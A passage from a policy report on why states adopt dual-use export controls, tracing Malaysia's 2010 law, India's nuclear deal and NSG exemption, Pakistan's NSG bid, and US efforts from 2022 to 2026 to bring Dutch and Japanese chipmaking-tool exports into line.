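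Peterson offers more direct evidence of outside pressure. He examined trade between pairs of countries since the Cold War and found that countries other than the United States sold fewer dual-use goods to states under relevant American sanctions. He proposes that governments enforce their controls more strictly to avoid seeming to undermine Washington, and that companies see more risk in the sales. The trade pattern can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves a change in government policy. Suppliers might also have cut their sales without American sanctions, because a country that starts a nuclear programme or a war may alarm them directly.

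Some governments may adopt controls because they see themselves as part of a community of democracies. Heim (2003), in *Explaining Regime Formation*, used a regression to test this idea on the Wassenaar Arrangement and found that it explained the behaviour of developed states much better than the behaviour of developing ones. A concrete reward or threat is a more promising explanation for developing states.

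### Members differ in practice and still receive smuggled goods

Whether a country belongs to a regime or has adopted its rules is a poor guide to how it handles individual shipments. Pryor's University of Washington dissertation, *Beyond Economics and Security* (2016), compares how the United States, Britain and Japan controlled dual-use exports to China from the late 1990s. All three belong to the same regimes and have capable bureaucracies, yet they treated even the same technologies differently. Pryor argues that economic and security interests explain only part of the difference, which also depends on the defence ministry's role in licensing and the kind of threat officials associate with a technology.

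One of Pryor's examples is surveillance software, which all 41 Wassenaar members agreed to control in December 2013. The EU put the controls into effect in 2014, but the US government met such strong opposition from companies, members of Congress and civil society groups that in March 2016 it said it would propose removing them. Pryor also cites a 2004 report that European and Japanese governments had approved sales to China of chipmaking equipment at least two generations more advanced than the Wassenaar threshold.

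Because all three countries were long-standing members, the dissertation cannot explain why an outsider would adopt the rules. But it gives reason for caution about the statistical studies, which treat countries with the same law or memberships as alike. If close allies apply one list so differently, two recent adopters may differ even more.

To study what happens when controls fail, Starks took illegal export cases published by the US Commerce Department and traced each shipment from country to country. His analysis covers 786 dual-use cases from 2008 to 2022, with 1,039 recorded transfers among 100 states. He used an exponential random graph model, which compares the observed network with simulated networks of the same size, because ordinary regression assumes that each transfer is independent of the others. That assumption is implausible when smugglers choose a route partly for where it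 leads.

A few countries, notably the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, handled much of the onward trade. Illegal transfers were more common between countries whose capitals are close together. More globalised economies appeared in these transfers less often than Starks had expected, perhaps because their customs services are better.

States that belonged to more supplier regimes received more illegal shipments. The coefficient was 0.153 per regime, which means about 17 per cent more recorded transfers for each additional membership if it is read as in an ordinary count model. Membership had no significant effect on how often a state sent illegal goods onwards. In a simpler model that combined receiving and sending, membership had no effect.

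Starks thinks the result comes from conduit countries that belong to several regimes and attract less scrutiny from exporting governments. But conduits also pass on the goods they receive, so members should have sent more as well. Another possible explanation is that American companies sell more to regime members, which would give smugglers more shipments to divert. The model can't test this because it doesn't measure legal trade between each pair of countries. It also uses only American cases, because no other government publishes violations in such detail. The United States may detect more violations in countries that cooperate with its investigators.

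The study therefore supports proximity and trade routes as explanations of smuggling, but it can't show that joining a regime makes a country's controls worse. It does not compare countries before and after they adopt controls, and it gives a non-member with strict laws the same score as one with none.

### Malaysia's six-year delay

In early 2004 Malaysia learned that a nuclear smuggling network had been making components for Libya's nuclear programme at a factory near Kuala Lumpur. The network was run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, told the police to investigate. His government also questioned President Bush's account of Malaysia's role, while the United States urged Malaysia to tighten its export controls. The police published their findings on 20 February, and two months later Resolution 1540 made export controls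 a legal duty. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

Malaysia had little reason to hurry to adopt controls. The components were for a distant country, so controls would do little for Malaysia's own security, and its economy depended on exports and on moving goods quickly through its ports. Singapore, its neighbour and rival port, already had a general law on strategic goods, but Malaysia did not follow its example.

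Malaysia did cooperate where it had more at stake. In 2004 it joined the American Container Security Initiative, which places US customs officers in foreign ports to screen containers bound for the United States. Joining helped protect Malaysian exporters' access to a major market without requiring a licensing system for goods going elsewhere.

Najib Razak became Malaysia's prime minister in April 2009. As deputy prime minister he had praised defence cooperation with the United States, and he wanted closer relations with the Obama administration, which had made nuclear security a priority. That September, according to a Bloomberg report that Jones and Karreth cite, Iran was obtaining American military technology through middlemen in Malaysia. The lower house of parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in early April 2010, about a week before Najib attended Obama's Nuclear Security Summit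 in Washington. There, Obama congratulated him on his stance on weapons of mass destruction.

Interviews with Malaysian officials and civil society groups suggest that the most important factors were the promise of political and economic rewards from outside, above all from the United States, and the change of leadership. International norms seem to have mattered less. The timing supports this, since both the scandal and the UN duty were six years old when the law passed, while the new prime minister and the summit were recent. But Najib took office only a few months after Obama, so we can't tell from Malaysia alone whether American offers would have persuaded his predecessor.

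Malaysia's act required permits to export or trans-ship listed goods and to move some of them through the country, and it also covered brokers. The penalties were severe, including death in some cases where an illegal export caused loss of life. It is hard to tell how well Malaysia enforces the act, because few governments publish detailed accounts of violations, but smugglers continued to use the country. In December 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that it accused of buying drone parts for Iran through front companies in Malaysia and elsewhere. The act still gave the government a power it had lacked in 2004, and in 2025 Malaysia used it to require permits for the re-export of American AI chips.

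### Do the statistics agree with the bargains?

The studies and country cases broadly agree that outside pressure influences whether states adopt controls. Peterson found that suppliers respond to American sanctions, and *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* links foreign aid and security interests to fuller implementation of the resolution. Israel, South Africa, Ukraine and Malaysia all adopted controls while the United States was offering or withholding something they wanted. Jones and Karreth's trade figures make it plausible that some adopters also gained easier access to technology.

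Capacity looks more important in statistical studies than in accounts of individual bargains, probably because the two kinds of evidence cover different states. Governments bargain hardest with countries that have dangerous goods to sell or a port that smugglers use, and most of these countries can run a licensing office if they choose to. A study of all UN members includes many poor states that have neither, and for them a shortage of trained staff may be the main obstacle. Malaysia had the means to pass a law long before 2010, so attributing its delay to a lack of capacity would be misleading.

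Annual data also omit much of what happens in a bargain. Israel's pledge came six days after American sanctions on its customer, and Malaysia's lower house voted about a week before a summit, but a yearly dataset would record only that a law appeared. It would miss the secret arrangements of Sweden and Switzerland.

The effect of foreign aid is especially hard to judge. The 2019 dissertation suggests that donors could use its results to identify countries likely to make good use of assistance. If donors already choose countries this way, aid will correlate with implementation even where it has no effect. A fairer test would compare similar states that were offered aid at different times for reasons unrelated to their readiness. None of these studies does that, so the timing of individual bargains remains the better evidence of why a particular state adopted controls.

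## 2004–2022: India's nuclear bargain and the pledges that followed

India promised to follow NSG and MTCR rules as part of a deal with the United States that opened nuclear trade to India, even though it had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The two governments published most of the terms, so India's promises are easier to match to the rewards than China's were. Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates later made their own NSG declarations, as Israel had done in 2004, but their rewards are much harder to identify.

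### Why India reconsidered the regimes

The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. It also refused to open its whole nuclear programme to inspection, a condition the NSG had set for buyers since 1992. Sood (2018), a former Indian diplomat, writes in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* that India saw the regimes as a kind of neo-colonialism that kept civilian technology from developing countries.

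India began building its own export controls well before the United States offered it nuclear trade. It introduced controls on certain chemicals in 1993, after such chemicals from Indian manufacturers had reached Iran and Iraq, where chemical weapons were in use. It added lists of nuclear and other sensitive goods in 1995 and combined the lists in 2000. Sood also mentions the fear of terrorist groups and the economic reforms that were replacing India's old licensing system. India's own security therefore explains some of its controls, but not its later promise to follow rules written by other states.

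A more direct exchange began in January 2004 with the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a programme in which India tightened its export controls and the United States eased its technology restrictions. By September the United States had taken the headquarters of India's space agency off the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations (White House, 2004). In an American cable of 14 July 2005, an Indian official confirmed that the cabinet had approved matching India's control list to those of the MTCR and the NSG (WikiLeaks, 2005). Washington had asked for this as one of the last steps in the programme. India had therefore already agreed to copy the lists four days before its better-known promise to President George W. Bush.

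### The exchange of July 2005

Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush undertook to seek changes in American law and to work with allies to "adjust international regimes" so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology. Singh replied that India would be ready to:

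- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, for the civilian facilities
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- work with the United States towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce such material, from countries that lack it
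- pass comprehensive export control laws, match its lists to those of the MTCR and the NSG, and adhere to both sets of guidelines.

India did not have to join the NPT, give up any weapons or stop making material for new ones.

The two governments wanted different things from the deal. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, says Washington saw India as a counterweight to China. Stewart and Sultan (2019), in *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, give more weight to India's energy needs and the American nuclear industry's hope for sales. They also think India partly wanted recognition as the equal of other nuclear powers. Sood denies that reactor sales drove the deal and describes it as an attempt to end decades of mistrust.

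That mistrust slowed the negotiations. The United States had cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station after the 1974 test, so India would accept permanent inspections only with assurances of fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which let the president waive the legal bars to trade once he determined that India had met a list of conditions. The two governments agreed the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007. The agreement divided India's governing coalition, and Singh narrowly won a confidence vote. The IAEA's board then approved the new safeguards on 1 August 2008.

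### When India promised what

The NSG dates India's adherence to 9 May 2016, while other accounts date India's commitment to the regimes to 2008. The original texts explain why the dates differ.

| Date | Document | What India said about the regimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July 2005 | Joint statement with the United States | It would be ready to match its lists to the MTCR's and NSG's and adhere to both sets of guidelines |
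| 5 September 2008 | Statement by the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee | It had taken the necessary steps by matching its lists and "committing to adhere" |
| 8 September 2008 | Letter from the foreign secretary to the head of the IAEA | It adhered to the NSG guidelines |
| 9 May 2016 | Diplomatic note to the head of the IAEA | It adhered to the NSG guidelines and would act on the versions of June 2015 |

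India's 2005 promise was conditional. Mukherjee (2008) made it a public commitment in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, and three days later a letter from the foreign secretary turned the NSG part into a declaration of adherence. India referred to that letter in a note of May 2016, which the IAEA circulated. The French version, *Communication reçue de la mission permanente de l’Inde* (2016), confirms the note's date, and the Chinese version includes the reference to the 2008 letter. India therefore renewed its adherence in 2016 rather than declaring it for the first time. The NSG counts only the 2016 communication, perhaps because its procedure calls for a letter intended for publication.

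The timing and wording of the 2008 promises closely fit a bilateral deal. Mukherjee repeated the 2005 export control clause almost word for word. The foreign secretary wrote to the IAEA two days before Bush had to certify India's conduct to Congress. In *Presidential Determination No. 2008–26* (Federal Register, 2008), dated 10 September, Bush listed India's adherence to both regimes among the findings that allowed him to waive the legal bars. He referred to each regime's procedures for unilateral adherence, although the MTCR had no formal procedure until 2014.

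The NSG's decision refers only to India's promise to follow the NSG guidelines. India evidently made the MTCR promise to satisfy Washington, which had asked for it as part of a nuclear power deal.

### How the NSG agreed to an exemption

The NSG's first meeting on the exemption, in late August 2008, ended without the necessary consensus. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted to attach more conditions. China proposed none but insisted that the other members satisfy these six. The US Congress was due to adjourn at the end of September for the elections, and a Reuters report in Dawn said that without an exemption within days, the deal might face an uncertain future under a new president.

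Mukherjee made his statement on the second day of the next meeting. Diplomats told Reuters that members welcomed it, though some thought it did not go far enough. According to Sood, phone calls between capitals then persuaded the six governments to drop their objections. President Hu Jintao had declined a call from Singh, but Bush reached him. The Chinese delegation stayed away when the others made the decision early on 6 September. Sood thinks China did not want to be the only country blocking the decision.

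The exemption in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734* (2008) allows members to sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, even though India's other facilities remain closed to inspectors. Members must tell each other about the nuclear exports they approve, and the group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines. The exemption is based on India's commitments, including its moratorium on nuclear testing, but would not end automatically if India tested a weapon. Any member that saw a problem could ask for consultations.

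### What each side received

India soon found suppliers. It signed an agreement with France on 30 September 2008 and one with Russia on 5 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The French company Areva supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. By 2024, Hibbs counted agreements with at least ten NSG supplier states.

American companies gained much less. On 10 September 2008, the day of Bush's certification, the Indian foreign secretary wrote that India intended to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. But in 2010 India passed a law that could make suppliers as well as operators pay for damage from a reactor accident, and American firms held back. Hibbs reports that none of the 12 plants India had planned with American and French companies had materialised by 2024. Officials from the supplier countries told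 him the liability law was the biggest obstacle.

India's main reward, the NSG exemption, is now hard to take away because withdrawing it would require a consensus. Hibbs considers the risk of withdrawal minimal. The United States kept some leverage of its own by insisting in the negotiations that another Indian nuclear test would end its cooperation. In the Hyde Act, U.S. Congress (2006) added that if American exports to India stopped, the United States should not encourage other countries to continue theirs.

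This makes India's conduct after 2008 a useful test of whether it would keep its promises once it had the main reward. Stewart and Sultan found that it was issuing a few hundred export licences a year, so its control system was working and not just published. Balachandran, Kazi and Patil (2016), in *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, say there is no evidence that India has tried to export bomb material or the technology to make it. They wrote for an institute funded by India's defence ministry. By their account, India's record was also good before the deal, so the exemption can't explain much of it. India also still wanted a further reward, membership of the regimes.

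### Membership in three regimes and the dispute over the fourth

In November 2010 President Barack Obama announced American support for India's membership in all four regimes. India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, but Italy blocked the application that October. Italy was angry about India's long prosecution of two Italian marines who had shot dead two Indian fishermen. The two governments settled the matter, and India joined in June 2016. It then joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

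The MTCR's members asked less of India than they had of South Africa. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, American policy requires new members outside the five recognised nuclear powers to give up Category I ballistic missiles. India joined while developing intercontinental-range missiles. Hibbs notes that soon after joining, India partnered with Russia to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile, a project criticised by Western members that had supported India's entry.

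The NSG has been harder to enter. India applied in May 2016, within days of its note to the IAEA. India's foreign ministry gave the date as 12 May in a statement quoted in The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest*, while The Wire cites a letter to the NSG's chair dated 10 May. India may have delivered the letter two days after dating it.

The dispute concerns rules that the NSG adopted in 2001. They list five factors that members should consider when a state applies:

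- whether it can supply goods on the control lists
- whether it follows the guidelines
- whether it has a legal system of export controls
- whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty and complies with it
- whether it supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

India does not belong to any such treaty. In 2011 the United States argued that the factors were considerations and that a candidate did not have to meet all of them. France helped found the NSG while still outside the NPT, and Argentina joined the group a year before it joined the NPT. But Argentina had already opened its whole nuclear programme to inspection, so it is a weak precedent for a country that keeps nuclear weapons.

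China wants the NSG to agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT before it considers any one of them. Balachandran and his co-authors object that China ignored the group's rules when it joined in 2004. A candidate must already have declared that it adheres to the guidelines, but China wrote that it would follow them "once admitted". This example shows that the group can overlook its own procedure, but it doesn't settle whether a state outside the NPT can join, because China had joined the treaty twelve years earlier.

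Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, suggested benchmarks that would let a state outside the NPT make specific commitments in place of the NPT commitments it lacked. Later that year Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, drew up nine commitments. They included separating civilian from military facilities and not testing weapons, according to Sheikh (2025), in *The NSG, Non-NPT States, and the Future of Nonproliferation Norms*. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the plan favoured India over Pakistan.

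China is one of several obstacles. Participants told Hibbs that several significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not support admitting either country in 2024, including some that officially backed India. An official from one NSG government told him that "India has been difficult" inside the other regimes but gave no details because of confidentiality rules. Sheikh still treated both applications as unresolved in December 2025.

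Membership would add little to India's nuclear trade, since the exemption already lets it import reactors and fuel. In 2016 India argued that its climate commitments under the Paris Agreement made the application urgent, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reports. But even Sood, who supports the bid, says membership would not have improved on the advantages India gained in 2008 and would mainly have acknowledged it as a responsible nuclear power. India would also gain a say in future rules. Prestige explains the application better than trade does. After the NSG did not admit it, India kept working towards joining the other regimes, hoping that membership in them would strengthen its case.

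### Pakistan follows nine days later

Pakistan declared its adherence to the NSG guidelines on 18 May 2016 and applied for membership the next day. Sartaj Aziz, the prime minister's foreign policy adviser, said that "our strategy was to apply after India did" and that the application had been ready for three months. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India.

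Pakistan had little to change at home. It had passed an export control act in 2004, the year A. Q. Khan's smuggling network came to light. By 2019, according to Stewart and Sultan, it had not issued a single nuclear export licence, even for dual-use goods, so it probably lost no sales by making the declaration. On paper, its guidelines were in some ways stricter than India's. They required a buyer to have safeguards on all its relevant nuclear material, while India required only the safeguards that applied to the transfer.

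Trade is a poor explanation for the declaration. Adherence brings no right to buy anything, and India gained access to the market through an exemption, which Pakistan did not receive. Pakistan could already buy reactors from China, which kept building them there despite objections from other NSG members. Sood believes that Pakistan would have preferred a nuclear deal like India's, and Pakistani writers such as Sheikh present membership as a route to equal rights in civilian nuclear technology. Such hopes may explain why Pakistan wanted to join at some point, but not why it waited for India.

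Pakistan's desire for equal treatment with India explains the timing much better. That desire was partly practical, because the NSG decides by consensus and India could have blocked Pakistan's application indefinitely if it had joined first. In June 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, assured members in a letter that India would judge other applications on their merits. Pakistan instead asked for criteria that would apply to both countries.

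Pakistan has received neither an exemption nor a seat, but its application helped prevent India from entering alone. With two candidates waiting, China could argue more plausibly that the group needed a general rule. Pakistan's application may not have decided the outcome, since China had already tried in April to block an Indian presentation to the NSG in Vienna.

Pakistan never got a bargain like India's, partly because the Khan network had damaged its reputation and Washington was not looking to it to balance China. It also had less to offer. Balachandran, Kazi and Patil point out that 17 of India's 23 reactors, counting those under construction, were built domestically, and India had no obligation to open them to inspection. It volunteered eight of them. Foreign suppliers had already required safeguards on all six of Pakistan's power reactors, so Pakistan had none left to offer.

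### Israel, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates

Israel, which already followed the MTCR guidelines, declared its adherence to the NSG guidelines in a letter of 13 August 2004, less than four months after Resolution 1540. The resolution may have prompted the letter, but only the timing supports this. Israel is unlikely to have been seeking membership. Sood does not expect it to join the NSG, because it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

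Namibia and Jordan have a clearer motive, because both later applied for membership and the NSG requires applicants to adhere first. Both belong to the NPT and need no exemption to buy civilian nuclear goods. Namibia is one of the world's largest uranium producers, so NSG rules directly affect one of its main exports, and as a member it could help write them. Jordan was planning its first nuclear power station when it declared its adherence in June 2017, and may have wanted to reassure suppliers. These interests could explain the applications, but they do not prove either government's reasons.

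The United Arab Emirates is the hardest of the four to explain. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States dates from 2009, and its first power reactor was already running when it sent its letter in January 2022, so neither can have been a reward for the declaration. Hibbs does not include it among the countries that had applied for membership by 2024. The UAE had a general reason to reassure exporters, since smugglers often moved dual-use goods through its ports and it wanted advanced foreign technology. It later pursued that interest by joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

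### Whether the exemption strengthened the rules

Supporters of the exemption argue that it brought a major nuclear power closer to the rules after three decades of isolation had failed to stop its weapons programme. India put eight more reactors under inspection, promised not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, and agreed to regular consultations about the guidelines. The NSG also needs cooperation from outsiders more than it once did. One member estimated in 2011 that 110 countries, more than half of them outside the group, could supply dual-use goods on its list.

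Critics reply that the NSG abandoned its most important condition, that a buyer open its whole nuclear programme to inspection. India got the trade without meeting this condition, while states that had given up the option of building nuclear weapons received no comparable concession. Some of those states objected at the NPT review conferences of 2010 and 2015. Stewart and Sultan add that India has kept a group of civilian facilities outside permanent safeguards. India can place these facilities under temporary safeguards while they use foreign fuel and end the safeguards afterwards, which some analysts fear could help its weapons programme.

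India's exemption may also have encouraged China to sell reactors to Pakistan. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it disclosed its existing projects there, and an American cable of November 2008 listed only one reactor still under construction. China later announced several more and claimed that its earlier commitments covered them. Sood defends the exemption but thinks it emboldened China. The timing fits, but China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme since long before 2008 and might have built the reactors anyway.

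The nuclear deal's gains are easier to trace than its losses, though smaller than supporters suggest. By July 2005, three years before the exemption, India had already passed its main export control law and agreed to copy the regimes' lists. The prospect of American technology probably encouraged those steps, but the additional inspections and the letter of adherence resulted more clearly from the deal. It is hard to show that India's treatment made any state less willing to accept inspections.

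The damage to the NSG's ability to admit new members is more visible. The group exempted only India and set no conditions under which other states outside the treaty could qualify. Pakistan could therefore demand equal treatment without having to meet a standard, and the members have not agreed on one since.

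## 2022–2026: bringing the makers of chip tools into line

In 2022 the United States wanted new international controls on chips and chipmaking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement was the obvious place for them, but it requires consensus, the same rule that has kept India out of the NSG, so Russia could block any addition to its control list. The United States wrote its own rules instead, then tried to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make tools that Chinese chip factories cannot easily replace, to adopt similar ones. Both countries belong to Wassenaar, but the American rules went beyond anything they had agreed to there, so they were in much the same position as an outsider deciding whether to follow a regime.

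### Why the United States acted alone

Wassenaar would have been a poor fit even without Russia. Members can usually add items only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. The founding document also rules out controls "against any state or group of states", while the United States wanted to target China. Some members had begun to coordinate controls outside the lists, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one", but CSIS found the improvement limited.

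On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and almost any American goods that would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers.

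The rules also required Americans to get a licence for any work that supported advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. The United States had previously applied such restrictions only to help with weapons of mass destruction. BIS justified the new rule by reasoning that support for advanced chipmaking could amount to support for those weapons.

Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many of the tools that American companies no longer could. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japan's toolmakers include Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. An American official told Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

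### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, after a reported three-way deal with Washington. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Dutch rules, which took effect in September, covered some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These are a generation older than its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones, which ASML has never shipped to China. In 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older DUV models, and Japan added certain electron microscopes and the technology for a new type of transistor.

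The allied controls were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict what Dutch and Japanese citizens did to support advanced chipmaking in China. He said it also would not create blacklists of Chinese companies or specifically control help to Chinese toolmakers. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume that it should refuse a licence, whereas the United States generally does.

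The gap on servicing matters because chipmaking machines need regular repairs, calibration and software updates. A Chinese factory that had bought its machines before the controls took effect could keep them running with help from the manufacturer's engineers, although an American engineer would have needed a licence to do the same work.

The delay between announcement and enforcement also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of that 72 per cent increase may have been ordinary expansion, since the figures cover all chipmaking equipment, but buyers had an obvious reason to buy early.

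### What they stood to lose

China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has told investors to expect China's share to be about 20 per cent in 2026 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The falling share would make further restrictions less painful, but these percentages do not show whether ASML is selling less to China or just more elsewhere.

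Allies also had to consider retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with Washington "will not be without consequences". China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic security powers, which give it the legal means to act on such threats. In October 2024 it issued an export control regulation that provides for a blacklist like the American one.

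The Netherlands and Japan cooperated only in part, as Finland had in the 1950s when it kept selling its own tankers to the Soviet Union. They restricted exports of their more advanced tools but kept much of the remaining trade, including servicing.

Their motives are hard to establish because the governments did not publish the terms of the 2023 deal. The timing, a few months after the American controls, suggests they were responding to Washington. The Dutch government cited public security to justify its rules, but this is weak evidence of its motive because the provision it used, Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, lets a member state control unlisted goods only for reasons of public security or human rights.

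### Licence Exception IEC: a reward for equivalent controls

In September 2024 the United States created a standing reward for countries with matching export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) announced worldwide controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking tools, technology for the newest type of transistor, and equipment for printing metal parts. The same rule introduced Licence Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"), which lets companies export an item without applying for an American licence if the destination country has equivalent national controls on it.

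BIS publishes a table of eligible countries and items, so a government can qualify for one technology without matching the controls on all of them. Congress offered much the same bargain in 1985, under section 5(k), to countries outside CoCom that agreed to comparable controls. Congress also promised licence-free trade in 1988, but no country had received it by 1991, whereas the exception came with a list of eligible countries from the start.

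IEC makes it easier to trade with the United States but doesn't replace lost sales in China. It may be useful to a country that buys American quantum equipment, but ASML would gain little from it compared with what it could lose in China. The exception came after several countries had announced or adopted controls, so it can't have been their original reason for acting unless their governments expected something similar. It may have encouraged others to follow.

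### The foreign direct product rule: a penalty for not matching

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS has repeatedly widened the rule for chips. In December 2024, BIS applied it to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any amount of "U.S.-origin integrated circuits", and counted chips made on American machines as American. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth. A toolmaker could therefore remove most of the American parts from its tools and still need an American licence.

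BIS exempted Japanese and Dutch suppliers because their governments had pledged similar controls. South Korea received no exemption, so the rule covered its chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors use. South Korea could qualify for an exemption later by adopting equivalent controls.

To see why the exemption matters, suppose a Chinese company wants to buy a machine that etches patterns into silicon, for use in a factory that makes advanced logic chips. Both the American and Japanese lists cover this type of machine, and its control board contains a chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American equipment.

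If the machine comes from Japan, its maker applies to the Japanese government. The chip would normally bring the sale under the FDPR, but the exemption means the maker does not need an American licence. The government may refuse, but it doesn't have to start from a presumption of denial. If it approves the sale, the maker's engineers can also install and repair the machine, because Japan restricts such services only when they would contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

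The chip on the control board alone brings an identical machine from South Korea under American law. The maker needs an American licence even if the South Korean government has no objection, and BIS would probably refuse it. If South Korea adopted equivalent controls and gained the exemption, its own government would again decide whether to grant the licence.

IEC would instead affect the toolmakers' imports of American instruments covered by the September 2024 rule. If BIS's table lists Japan but not South Korea for an instrument, the Japanese company can receive it without a licence application, while the Korean company has to wait for approval.

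Governments therefore benefit from matching mainly because they keep control over their own companies' exports. Israel gained similar control over its missile exports through its 1991 pledge. But an exempt country can still approve sales that Washington would refuse, and some members of Congress want to prevent such sales.

### Legal power, will and enforcement

CSIS finds that allies generally have the legal power to control chips and chipmaking equipment that are not on the four regimes' lists, so American pressure could work without allies first passing new laws. The Netherlands used an EU regulation from 2021, and Japan used a law from 1949. The survey therefore attributes the remaining gap partly to political will and the capacity to enforce controls, but it leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance caused the delay in 2023.

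Some gaps come from differences in law. The allies have nothing comparable to the FDPR, and EU countries can restrict a particular company only through sanctions law. Japan has a list of restricted companies, but it covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

The United States and its allies differ on servicing partly because they interpret their rules differently. Allied governments can already control services that contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but they do not treat advanced chipmaking as such a case, whereas BIS decided in 2022 that it could be one. A willing ally might also use other laws. South Korea has used a law on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens' work for the Chinese chip industry.

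An export control can also fail because it covers only goods made at home. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no rule like the FDPR to cover goods made abroad. A government determined to restrict exports of chipmaking tools could have the same problem if its companies can make them in another country.

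### The MATCH Act

BIS tightened its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS made no substantive update after December 2024. The Trump administration considered loosening the controls. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress responded with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would require the government to act on allied exports by a fixed date.

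The bill in its original form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out this sequence:

- American officials start negotiations with the countries that make the tools as soon as the bill becomes law.
- Within 60 days they list the equipment and Chinese factories to control.
- Within 90 days they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade allies.
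- Within 150 days they either certify that every supplier country has matched the controls or name those that have not.
- For any country they name, they extend American jurisdiction to its tools, either directly, as the FDPR does, or by restricting the use of American parts inside them.

The nationwide controls would cover all immersion DUV machines, which include ASML's most advanced tools after EUV, and other equipment that China cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. Foreign-owned factories already in China would be exempt from these controls. The bill would also require a licence to service any covered equipment at listed factories, and would require officials to refuse these licences.

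An ally's controls would need only "the same practical effect" as the American rules, a test close to the "comparable in practice" standard of section 5(k). Once an ally met this test, the United States could lift its own controls on that country's exports. But it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

This is a less generous bargain than Israel's missile exemption, because American officials would keep judging an ally's controls after accepting them.

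Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's main sponsor in the House, offered a milder version at a committee meeting on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and no longer requires officials to refuse every servicing licence. But it suggests removing allies' exemptions from American licensing as one way to enforce the deadline. The Dutch and Japanese exemptions of December 2024 would be an obvious target. The committee advanced the bill the same day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

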